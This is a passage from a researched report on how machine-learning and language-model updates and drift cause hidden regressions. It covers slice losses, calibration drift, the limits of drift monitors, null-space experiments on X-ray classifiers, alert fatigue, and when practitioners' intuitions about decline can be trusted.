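| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | Xu and Wu |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | Xu and Wu |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | Xu and Wu |
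| Llama 3 to 3.1 | University-level knowledge | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% | Cacioli |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | University-level knowledge | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% | Cacioli |

Xu and Wu found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine of their comparisons. A team that tolerated a fall of up to three points in the average score would have passed all six updates in the table, although the models had become reliably worse on between 4% and 13% of the questions. These percentages would be lower in many real workloads, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were neither always right nor always wrong. Cacioli's evidence is weaker for Qwen than for Llama, because the number of Qwen regressions was within the range that shuffling the version labels could produce.

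Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, also tested the update from Llama 3 to 3.1 on questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points in their test but rose by 1.6 in Cacioli's. The two studies used different samples and settings, which could explain why the averages moved in opposite directions. In both studies, many individual answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In Sheng and Lu's test, the old version answered 951 of 3,000 questions correctly. The new version got 277 of those wrong, but it must have correctly answered roughly 260 that the old version had got wrong.

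The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how well a passage answers a search query, using human grades as the standard. With a short direct prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement by 20 to 22 points. With a prompt that first scored the passage against a list of questions, agreement rose by one to six points. A team using the second prompt would have seen a modest improvement, yet 11.5% of the grades had gone from right to wrong. (Yu and colleagues describe such figures as shares of the earlier correct grades, but their accuracy results fit only if they are shares of all grades.)

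Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times to rule out random variation and found that average agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. Individual grades could still have changed between runs, with the changes cancelling out in the average.

Scoring rules can also determine whether a change appears in the score. On the instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower under a looser rule that ignores some surface formatting. A person reading the answers might not care about the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

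### Gains and losses in different slices

A slice is a subgroup of cases or traffic that a team examines separately from the average. If accuracy rises by three points in a slice containing 70% of the cases and falls by seven points in a slice containing the other 30%, the average stays the same, because 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7. People who work mostly in the smaller slice see a clear decline.

Cacioli found this pattern across four subjects. After the Llama update, more answers improved than got worse in economics, law and psychology, but in physics only 66 improved for every 100 that got worse. After the Qwen update, physics improved, but in law only 80 answers improved for every 100 that got worse. The published average rose both times, even though a physicist using Llama and a lawyer using Qwen could each have reported a decline.

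Similarly, in Xu and Wu's data, the average on the knowledge test rose by 2.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, while accuracy on its 57 medical questions fell from 71.3% to 68.1%. That is too few questions to be good evidence that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5.4 at medicine in general.

These slices group questions by subject, but a practitioner may divide the work differently. A radiologist might group scans with metal implants, and a programmer might group requests that involve an old codebase. If performance drops only within such a group, the drop can be obvious to the person who handles those cases but barely change the scores for whole specialties or programming languages.

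### The same ranking with different probabilities

Many clinical models produce a probability, and developers often judge them by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so any change that preserves the order leaves the AUROC the same.

Suppose the triage model, which raises a red flag at 20% risk, was perfectly calibrated until an update made it overconfident by squaring the odds of every prediction. For a patient with a 20% risk, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, which lowers the prediction to 5.9%. For a patient with an 80% risk, the prediction rises to 94%. The AUROC doesn't change, and neither does accuracy if the team counts a prediction above 50% as a yes. But a patient now needs a true risk of 33% to reach the 20% threshold, so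 everyone between 20% and 33% loses the red flag. A nurse who has learned to treat 6% as reassuring now sees that figure for patients with a 20% chance of needing intensive care.

Statisticians describe such errors with the equation

log(actual odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

where a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. A well-calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. In the example, b has dropped to 0.5. The winter virus described earlier, which multiplied every patient's odds by 2.25, changes a to 0.81 and leaves b at 1. In that case the model is unchanged and gives the same output for the same patient, so prediction churn is zero as well.

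Researchers have known about calibration drift for some time. One example is the nine-year study of kidney-injury models by Davis and colleagues (2017). *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* describes another older example, in which the calibration of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, drifted as the patient population changed.

More recently, *Validation is not enough* reported that calibration worsened before ranking did in several deployed clinical systems, while AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. Missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available were more strongly associated with the decline than patient demographics were. This does not establish the cause, but it suggests that a team that monitors only the patient mix may miss the source of the decline.

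A model can rank patients well even when its predicted risks are far off. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from another location. The AUROC was close to 0.90, but the calibration slope was 0.304 and only about 61 events occurred for every 100 predicted. Because this test involved a change of location rather than the passage of time, it does not show how quickly calibration would worsen in a deployed system. Some types of model also seem to stay better calibrated than others. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* reviews a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a slope near 1 in later periods, while models built from many decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

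### More variation from one run to the next

Suppose one version of a chatbot always answers the same 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly and fails the other 200. A second version has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time it is asked. Both average 80%. If a user asks the same question twice, the first version is right both times or wrong both times. The second is right once and wrong once 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The average score would barely show this difference, because the second version's score on the 1,000 questions would vary by only about 1.3 points from run to run.

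The two versions require different ways of working. A user of the first can learn which questions to avoid, but that knowledge doesn't help with the second. Repeating a question doesn't help with the first version, but if the second answers each question five times and its errors are independent, the majority of the five answers will be right 94% of the time. Someone who has adapted to one version would have to change habits after switching to the other, and could reasonably call the new one unreliable.

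Real updates have both increased and reduced the variability between runs. Cacioli's reliability figures imply that two runs of Llama 3 on the same question differed in correctness about 10% of the time, compared with 13% for Llama 3.1. For Qwen, the rate fell from about 5% to 2%. Llama's average score also rose slightly, which shows that variability can grow without a fall in the score. The change in variability was small, however, so it doesn't show that users would notice.

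Cost and length can also become less predictable. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, the median request used 992 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) with GPT-5.5 and 1,118 with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 13% more. The 5% of requests that used the most tokens each took at least 3,339 with the older model and 5,613 with the newer one, or 68% more. Xu and Wu cite Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who said publicly that his team had focused on average and median usage before releasing Sol and had missed cases where usage was much higher.

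### Can a team simply track every slice?

In the example of the moving errors, tracking categories A and B separately would make the change obvious. If each contains 500 cases, accuracy rises from 80% to 100% in A and falls from 100% to 80% in B. But a team has to know about A and B beforehand, and it will usually have many other slices to watch.

If 20 slices are each tested at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰, assuming the tests are independent). A stricter level for each test fixes this, but each slice then needs nearly twice as many labelled cases for the same statistical power. Xu and Wu used a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the questions flagged. It works well for finding candidates that people then need to investigate.

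Slicing the data also quickly leaves too few cases in each slice. Xu and Wu's knowledge test has 500 questions in 13 disciplines, nine of which have fewer than 20 questions, including law with six and sociology with one. Accuracy on the four questions about military science went from 54.5% to 27.0% and then to 43.0% over the three versions. Because each question received 50 answers per version, these figures are fairly precise for those four questions, but four questions are too few to measure accuracy in military science as a whole. Combining attributes makes the slices even smaller. Four attributes with five values each produce 625 combinations, so a month of 1,000 cases would average fewer than two per combination.

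The hardest problem is that a team must choose the slices in advance. If it tracks hospital site, age group and sex, and cases from A and B are spread evenly across those groups, it will see 90% in every group. Past updates may not help much with choosing better slices. In Cacioli's study, the changes on individual questions after the Llama update had almost no correlation (0.11) with those after the Qwen update. These were different model families, so successive updates of one family might resemble each other more.

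Sheng and Lu tried to predict which individual answers would go wrong without using named slices. They used measures such as the model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' probabilities, but no measure worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the 10% of requests with the highest predicted risk back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they examined, where the score rose by 1.8 points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

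A team can measure churn without naming slices, but for a chatbot it must first compare two runs of the old version. If those runs already differ on 10% of cases, a churn of 12% between versions is much less alarming than it looks. In Xu and Wu's data, comparing one answer per question from GPT-5.4 and Sol would have shown 32 gains and 31 losses on the instruction-following test, a net change of one question in 300. Across all nine comparisons, only about half of the losses seen in single answers were on questions where performance had reliably worsened.

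A short list of slices is still useful if the team chooses them based on how people use the output. A and B need separate accuracy figures because the operator catches 90% of the errors in one and 10% in the other. To find such differences, the team has to record which errors people correct and which they let through, or ask the operator which cases she no longer checks.

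## Why a detectable change, a relevant change and a harmful change are different

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, the team knows that some monitored quantity differs from its reference, but not whether the system's output has changed or become worse. Suppose the hospital in the triage example buys new blood-pressure cuffs that read three points higher than the old ones. The change is detectable because a test on enough recorded blood pressures will pick it up. If the model gives blood pressure no weight, its predictions stay the same. If it gives blood pressure a lot of weight, some patients gain or lose a red flag, and the change is relevant. It is harmful only if the new predictions are worse, and they could be better if, for instance, the model used to flag too few patients.

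Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, draw this distinction for X-ray classifiers. They define harm as a worse score on a chosen performance indicator, which is not the same as harm to patients. The score can get worse even when neither the inputs nor the outputs have changed, as happened with the triage model after the ventilation unit opened. An operational change usually involves a change in the outputs, because people work with those, but the score may stay the same or improve.

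### What different monitors can detect

Teams can look for drift in a model's inputs and outputs. If the model is a neural network, they can also look in its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output. Another option is to track explanations, meaning scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction.

| What the team monitors | Changes it can detect | Changes it can miss, or questions it leaves open |
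|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A new mix of patients, a new scanner, a broken data feed | Whether the model uses what changed; a new link between readings and outcomes |
| Internal representations | Changes in how the model encodes its inputs | Whether the later layers use what changed |
| Outputs | More flags, higher or lower probabilities | Cases that trade places while the overall spread stays the same; outputs that are now wrong because the world changed |
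| Explanations | Predictions that now depend on different inputs | More errors from a model that still relies on the same inputs |
| Performance on labelled cases | More errors or worse calibration, if the chosen indicator covers them | Anything that the average hides; recent changes, if labels arrive late |

A typical output monitor compares the overall spread of predictions in two periods, so it can miss changes in individual predictions. If an update to the triage model flags a different 12% of patients, the share flagged is still 12% and the monitor detects no change. Measuring prediction churn, the share of patients whose prediction differs between the two versions, would reveal it.

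### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the pandemic as a natural test of several of these monitors in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A classifier made a prediction for each of 14 findings in every image.

They compared three detection methods, all based on a test called maximum mean discrepancy. It measures how far apart two sets of cases are and how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. The image-based method applies the test to a 512-number summary of each X-ray, produced by a separate network. The output-based method applies it to the classifier's 14 outputs, and the combined method uses both.

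The classifier's average AUROC across the findings stayed roughly level through the first wave of COVID-19. The combined method detected the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Kore and colleagues say the changes were obvious to radiologists. Cloudy patches in both lungs, uncommon before March 2020, suddenly became common, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses.

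This does not establish that the drift was harmless. The classifier had no output for COVID-19, so its AUROC could not measure how well it handled the new disease. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software might have worked differently on reports about an unfamiliar disease. AUROC measures only ranking, but Kore and colleagues found that other averaged indicators were also less sensitive than the three detection methods to simulated changes in the patient mix. When they calculated the scores separately for each finding, some changed much more than the average, but they add that tracking all of them would be noisy and tiring.

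The detection methods also needed large samples to detect some changes. In one simulation, the researchers replaced a growing share of the recent images with images of men. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined method gave a significant result once the share reached 40%, but with 500 it gave none, even at 50%. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. COVID-19 was detectable with samples of 500, presumably because it changed the images far more than a larger share of men does.

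Sensitivity also varied between patient groups, and Kore and colleagues could not explain why. Replacing 5% of the images with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. A hospital that relied on such a monitor could learn of a change among its younger patients much sooner than one among its older patients.

Input monitoring can still be useful when performance looks stable. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks the AI's results for 90 men and 10 women each month because its patients used to be 90% men. The AI is wrong for seven of the men and two of the women, an error rate of 9%. If nine in ten patients are now women, the true error rate is about 19%. The monthly check still gives 9% until someone notices that the patients have changed and updates the sample.

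### A change that cannot affect the output

In the COVID-19 study, nobody could be certain how much of the detected change mattered to the classifier. Badea and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by constructing changes that, by simple algebra, could not affect the classifier.

They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that turn each image into a representation of 1,024 numbers, written h. The final layer then computes the outputs, z, as

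z = Wh + b

where W is a table of weights with one row for each output, and b is a list of constants. Suppose there is a list of numbers v for which Wv = 0. Adding v to the representation gives

W(h + v) + b = Wh + Wv + b = Wh + b

so every output stays the same. Mathematicians call the set of all such v the null space of W.

Suppose a model's representation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its only output is 2h₁ − h₂. The representation (3, 1) gives an output of 5. Adding (1, 2) changes the representation to (4, 3), but the output is still 5. Adding (100, 200) instead also leaves the output at 5. The representation can move any distance in that direction without affecting the output.

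Many such changes are possible in real classifiers. These two have 18 outputs, so at least 1,006 of the 1,024 independent directions in the representation have no effect on any output. The actual number was 1,013, because seven of the 18 outputs had weights so close to zero that they were effectively switched off.

To make the test realistic, Badea and colleagues started from the direction in which the representations of ordinary X-rays vary most. They subtracted the part that W responds to and added the remainder to the representation of every image. They tested three sizes of change in each of two models. Across these six interventions, the largest difference in any output was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

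A monitor of the representations raised an alarm for all six interventions, although none of them had changed the outputs. A monitor of the outputs therefore raised no alarms. A statistically sound alarm can thus be correct about a change in the representation and still give no reason to distrust the predictions.

Representation monitors can miss changes too, and in this study neither monitor was simply a more sensitive version of the other. The representation monitor first reduces the 1,024 numbers to 64 summary numbers, and it raised no alarm in six tests with a change chosen to fall outside those 64. The opposite experiment, on two other types of network, deliberately shifted the outputs with the smallest possible change to the representation. The representation monitor raised no alarm in any of those six tests. For the four larger shifts, the output monitor raised an alarm every time,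 and the predicted probabilities became less accurate.

### From alarms to harm

Badea and colleagues also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation and brightness, at three strengths each. Across both models, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. With unaltered images, each monitor gave one or two false alarms in 30 tests.

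Part of the gap may come from the null space, the directions in which the representations can change without affecting the five outputs under study. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representations (measured as squared distance) lay in these directions. The difference between 97% and 52% alone does not show which monitor is better, because some of the altered images may have left the classifiers' performance intact. Badea and colleagues therefore tested how well the size of each signal predicted the loss of performance.

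Their main indicator was the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For each signal, they fitted a simple formula on one model and nine kinds of image change, then used it to predict the harm to the other model from the tenth kind. Always guessing the average harm gave a typical error of 0.0148. Using the average shift in the predicted probabilities reduced this to 0.0068. The two signals based on representations had errors of 0.0153 and 0.0164, no better than guessing the average, even though they had flagged almost everything.

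However, the order reversed when the researchers measured harm as a loss of AUROC. Compared with guessing the average, the representation signals then had errors about 40% smaller, while the shift in probabilities had an error 63% larger. This second comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that one monitor may not be best for every purpose. A hospital that uses the classifier to rank patients might need a different monitor from one that acts on the probabilities.

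A detectable change may be an improvement. Calibration improved in 22 of the 60 combinations of model and image change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that a monitor built to track calibration may also raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated.

The study's plan required an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on the new images, but the two classifiers reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The plan had no rule for what to do if both failed, so Badea and colleagues kept them and narrowed their claims. The null-space result still holds because the algebra applies to a model of any quality. The results about predicting harm are less secure, since weak classifiers may respond differently to altered images. The two additional networks did exceed 0.75 and showed the same pattern in the null-space test, six alarms against none, but the researchers designed that part after seeing the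 main results. They also extended the null-space test afterwards, from protecting five outputs to protecting all 18. Finally, blurring or rotating an image in software is not the same as replacing a scanner or admitting different patients.

### Estimating performance without labels

When labels are late or missing, a team would like to estimate harm directly from detectable changes. Several methods attempt this by combining old labelled cases with new unlabelled ones.

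One way to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without labels is to use the model's confidence. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the model's known accuracy on those cases. If the model was right 90% of the time, the threshold is set so that 90% of its old predictions exceed it. If only 84% of new predictions exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 84%. In the paper's experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

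Another method estimates a model's accuracy by assuming that its probabilities are correct. If the model gives a patient an 80% chance of needing intensive care and predicts "yes", the method counts that prediction as 0.8 of a correct answer. The average of these values over all patients is the estimated accuracy. According to Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, this works when the probabilities are well calibrated and the sample is large enough.

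But calibration can drift. The earlier update squared the odds, which turned a predicted risk of 80% into 94%. The estimator would then estimate 94% accuracy on patients for whom the triage model is still right 80% of the time, so it would report an improvement that had not happened. After the ventilation unit opened, the same estimator would have reported no change, because the model's probabilities were the same as before.

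No calculation on a model's inputs and predictions alone can determine its accuracy, because two hospitals could have identical inputs and predictions but different outcomes. Garg and colleagues prove that, in general, working out a model's accuracy on new data without labels is as hard as finding the best possible model for those data. Every method of estimating accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of change has occurred. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) likewise states that meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without such an assumption.

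*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives an example of the harm a wrong assumption can do. A model predicts which users of a music streaming service will stop renewing their subscriptions. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It can also fall because a fault in the data pipeline has filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. A monitor of the inputs would show a drop in activity in both cases.

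The researchers compared two estimators. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and assumes that inactive users are as likely to leave now as they were before. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and carries over the old outcomes, assuming that only the recorded values have changed and that people behave as before. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases found.

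| What really changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault zeroed the activity data in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but did worse than assuming no change when it was false. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming no change.

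The proposed remedy is to record which steps in the data pipeline have failed and reproduce those failures on old labelled cases. This generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults, but it can only account for faults in parts of the pipeline where someone has added the necessary checks. *What Changed?* (2026) reports a monitor that distinguished changes in the inputs from changes in the link between inputs and outcomes without error. However, its test streams were simulated and each contained only one kind of change or none, so the result does not cover cases where both change at once.

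### Explanations that stay the same

Zafar and colleagues tested whether stable explanations, which suggest that a model still relies on the same inputs, are good evidence that it is working as before. They used SHAP, a popular method that scores each input's contribution to a prediction, on several datasets with added noise.

One of these sets concerned reoffending, so the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model predicted would reoffend. After strong noise in age and race, this rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% in the group that the study treats as protected, and from 10.17% to 36.17% in the other group. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group, so a drop in missed reoffenders must have offset most of the extra false positives.

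Age was not among the five most important inputs according to SHAP, either before or after the noise was added. In the study's wider comparison for this model, the same ten inputs stayed at the top under both kinds of noise that Zafar and colleagues tried, although one kind changed their order. An auditor who checked only whether the model still relied on the same inputs would have found nothing wrong, because the model still combined its inputs in the same way, even though some of them were now corrupted.

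Zafar and colleagues also trained a simple decision tree to imitate the model and compared the tree's most important inputs before and after the noise. This check showed a larger change. In a survey of household spending, only two of the tree's top five inputs remained after noise that barely changed the original model's AUROC. Their proposed framework, FMMO, calls for an audit if any of several such checks changes enough, and it did so in all 22 results they report. All of those results came from data with drift, so they cannot show how often the framework would raise a false alarm. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms and say it could lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alarms.

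### Too many alarms

Large companies can have the opposite of the sample-size problem in the COVID-19 study. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three sales-forecasting models at IBM in March 2022. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 13.5 million records in each sample, a gap of about 0.05 percentage points is significant at the 5% level.

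Every reported test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice, as forecast errors stayed stable throughout. A team that investigated every significant result in March would have found only harmless changes. The data covered at most a few weeks and included no decline in forecast accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the tests would have given useful warning of one.

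The fixed thresholds of the population stability index can also cause repeated false alarms when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data in which nothing changed. With a threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm every day when there were 50 cases a day, but on fewer than two days in 30 when there were 200. Singh warns that engineers begin to ignore or disable such alarms, but the simulation was small and did not test this.

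For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people who maintain these systems, mostly engineers, developers and managers rather than the clinicians or operators who use the output. Respondents found alert thresholds difficult to set and complained of alert fatigue. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people in banking, e-commerce and other industries. They classed the monitoring in four groups as early stage, meaning mainly manual work and basic tracking that teams rarely acted on. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) also lists alert quality and threshold choice among the reported difficulties.

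Widening a tolerance is the easiest way to get fewer false alarms, though none of this evidence measures how often teams do it. The approach is unreliable because harmless changes can be large. Leest and colleagues argue that a team cannot tell from a shift's size or source whether to intervene, and the null-space experiment gives an example. On the representation monitor's own scale, every harmless intervention was larger than at least 60% of the altered-image conditions for the same model. A tolerance wide enough to let even the smallest of these interventions pass would therefore have silenced most of the alarms about altered images, whether or not those images made the predictions worse. (Badea and colleagues chose the size of the interventions, so this shows what can happen, not how often it does.) A team that widens its tolerance this way gets fewer alarms, but a clinician or operator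 who then reports a real change is more likely to be told that every number is in range.

Badea and colleagues recommend matching the response to the type of alarm. If only the inputs or representations have changed, the team should check the scanner settings, the image processing and the mix of devices. It should recalibrate the model or go back to an earlier version only with evidence from the outputs or labelled cases, or under a rule agreed in advance. An input alarm then leads only to these checks, which makes it easier to keep the monitor sensitive.

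## What experienced practitioners notice and when their judgement is reliable

A new nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit noticed that a baby seemed sleepy and that its temperature had fallen over four readings in a row, so she turned up the heat in the incubator. Near the end of the shift, the experienced nurse who was training her walked past and saw that the baby's colour was off, its skin was mottled and its belly was slightly rounded. Its heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier, and its chart showed an unstable temperature. The experienced nurse fetched a doctor, who gave antibiotics at once. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

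*Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) uses this case to show how two people can reach different judgements from the same information. The new nurse thought the falling temperature meant that the baby was cold. She responded to each reading as it came, and by warming the incubator she may have made the next one look better than it should have. Staff who quietly repair an AI system's output can hide its decline in a similar way.

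Most research on this kind of noticing concerns patients, fires or chess positions. None of the studies of nurses' intuition described below tested whether people can detect a change in an AI system, so applying their findings to model drift requires some argument.

### Information that monitors lack

Experienced nurses interpret a measurement using what they know about the patient. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, interviewed 19 neonatal nurses about a bowel disease whose early signs also appear in babies without it. When a sign was out of range, experienced nurses searched the chart for another explanation. One or two early digestive signs made them suspicious, but they usually called a doctor or senior nurse only when at least two such signs appeared together with signs of infection.

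A nurse using the hypothetical triage model can apply the same kind of knowledge. If a patient takes a drug that slows the heart, a normal heart rate is less reassuring than usual, so the nurse may doubt a low predicted risk. A monitor that has only the recorded heart rate and the prediction cannot flag the prediction for this reason.

Practitioners also see the order of events. A programmer may notice that a coding assistant has reintroduced a bug it fixed half an hour earlier, or has stopped following an instruction from the start of the session. An indicator that scores each answer separately does not use that history.

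Practitioners also directly experience the extra work that errors create. Each missing artery outline at the Mayo Clinic meant extra work for a specialist, whatever the monthly failure rate. An error that looks plausible can take more work to deal with than a blank result because somebody has to find it first. However, practitioners can easily misjudge the cause of the extra work on a day when the department is short of staff.

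Practitioners who use a system for a long time also learn where it tends to fail, and this can make them sensitive to changes that barely affect the average. Suppose a specialist handles 20 cases a day, one of each of 20 familiar types, with a system that is wrong on 10% of every type. An update then raises the error rate for one type to 40%. The overall error rate rises only from 10% to 11.5%, and a monitoring team would need about 6,700 labelled cases from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

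The specialist sees 20 cases of the affected type in 20 working days, and the change raises the expected number of errors among them from two to eight. If she treats six or more errors as unusual, she has an 87% chance of noticing the change within a month. For any single type that has not changed, the chance of six or more errors is about 1%.

But she is watching 20 types. In a month when nothing has changed, there is about a 20% chance that at least one type will produce six or more errors. She also has to recognise the errors and remember roughly how many were normal, which few people could do accurately without notes. A team could be as sensitive as she is if it happened to track the affected type separately.

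### Recognition-primed decisions

The psychologist Gary Klein developed his account of expert intuition by studying the commanders of firefighting crews, who have to act before they can compare many options. He and his colleagues expected in 1986 to find that commanders weighed two options against each other. Usually they considered only one. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe the resulting recognition-primed decision model, which has four steps:

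1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar kind, drawing on patterns from more than ten years of real and imagined fires.
2. A plausible action comes to mind.
3. The commander imagines carrying it out, to see whether it would work in this particular fire.
4. If it would, the commander acts. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it, or moves on to the next most plausible action.

The model explains how people choose an action, but its first step, recognising a familiar situation, also helps to explain how they notice drift. Someone who recognises a situation has expectations about it. Kahneman and Klein say that experts spot an anomaly by detecting a break in a pattern, which they judge by how typical or familiar things seem. Someone who has read hundreds of a chatbot's answers to similar requests may sense a change this way without comparing any two answers side by side.

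People can recognise something without knowing which cues they are using. A child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how. A practitioner who says only that a system "seems off" may therefore have noticed something real, though the vagueness of the remark is not evidence that they have.

In 1986, the management researcher David Cowan proposed that people recognise a problem when the total of the discrepancies they have noticed crosses a threshold. A CUSUM chart works in much the same way. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 incidents, mostly from earlier interviews with nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters and others, and concluded that the theory did not fit them. The experienced nurse, for example, was alarmed at first glance, before she had looked at the temperature record. What counts as a discrepancy also depends on who is looking, whereas a CUSUM chart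 adds up a number that somebody has to choose beforehand.

This was a qualitative review with no count of how often each kind of noticing occurred. Interviewees described past events from memory, which can distort their accounts, and Klein and colleagues treat those accounts as a source of hypotheses.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied its successes. They expected to disagree but largely agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer signs that are reliably related to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice and quick, clear feedback. By these standards, a nurse's hunch about a sick infant is more trustworthy than a trader's hunch about a share price.

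Someone who works with an AI system has to learn both the task and how the system behaves. Knowledge of the task, such as what a neck artery looks like on a scan, still applies after a software update, but knowledge of the system, such as which scans it handles badly, may be outdated as soon as somebody changes the model or the harness. Players in the game that Bansal and colleagues designed faced only one update. If a vendor releases a change every few weeks, a practitioner may never finish learning one version before the next arrives.

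Randomness is a smaller obstacle to reliable judgement. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because skilled players make better bets over time, even though any single bet can lose. Similarly, a language model that answers the same question differently on different days can still have strengths and weaknesses that practitioners can learn. Learning them takes more examples, however, so frequent updates interfere with it more.

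A practitioner can notice that a pattern has broken as long as the old pattern held for long enough, but judging the new version requires experience with it. Soon after an update, an experienced user may therefore be fairly reliable on whether the system behaves differently but unreliable on whether it is worse overall. Knowing the cause requires other information, such as a change log.

Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals judge some parts of their work well and others poorly, and they consider this the rule. They mention auditors who judge accounts receivable well but are much worse at detecting signs of fraud. A radiologist could be right that an algorithm's outlines now end too early and still be wrong about whether it misses more arteries overall.

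Practitioners' opportunities to learn vary greatly. An imaging specialist sees a bad outline immediately, and a programmer can run the code. A triage nurse can learn the next day whether a patient went to intensive care, if someone tells her. A clinician who uses a five-year diabetes prediction gets almost no useful feedback. Nobody gets feedback on output they don't check, so errors can move unnoticed into a category that an operator has learned to skim.

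Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where people learn the wrong lesson "wicked".

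Sepsis alerts can lead to the opposite error. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient stays well, early treatment may have prevented sepsis, or the alert may have been false. A nurse who assumes the alert was false could come to distrust a model that is working.

A person's confidence is weak evidence that these conditions are met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often reflects how well the available information fits together, whatever its quality. A user who has read ten similar complaints about a chatbot may feel certain that it has declined, even if none of the people who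 complained had compared versions.

Human judgement also has a poor record against formulas. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mainly in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians with formulas. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. When formulas do better, it is usually because they use weak cues consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on another day.

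This is a good reason to use statistics rather than impressions to decide whether an average has moved. It is weaker evidence against practitioners who report drift, because the studies compared predictions about people and did not test whether anyone could notice that a formula had stopped working. Kahneman and Klein recommend replacing human judgement with an algorithm only where changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete, and even then they want people to supervise it.

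### Nurses' worry

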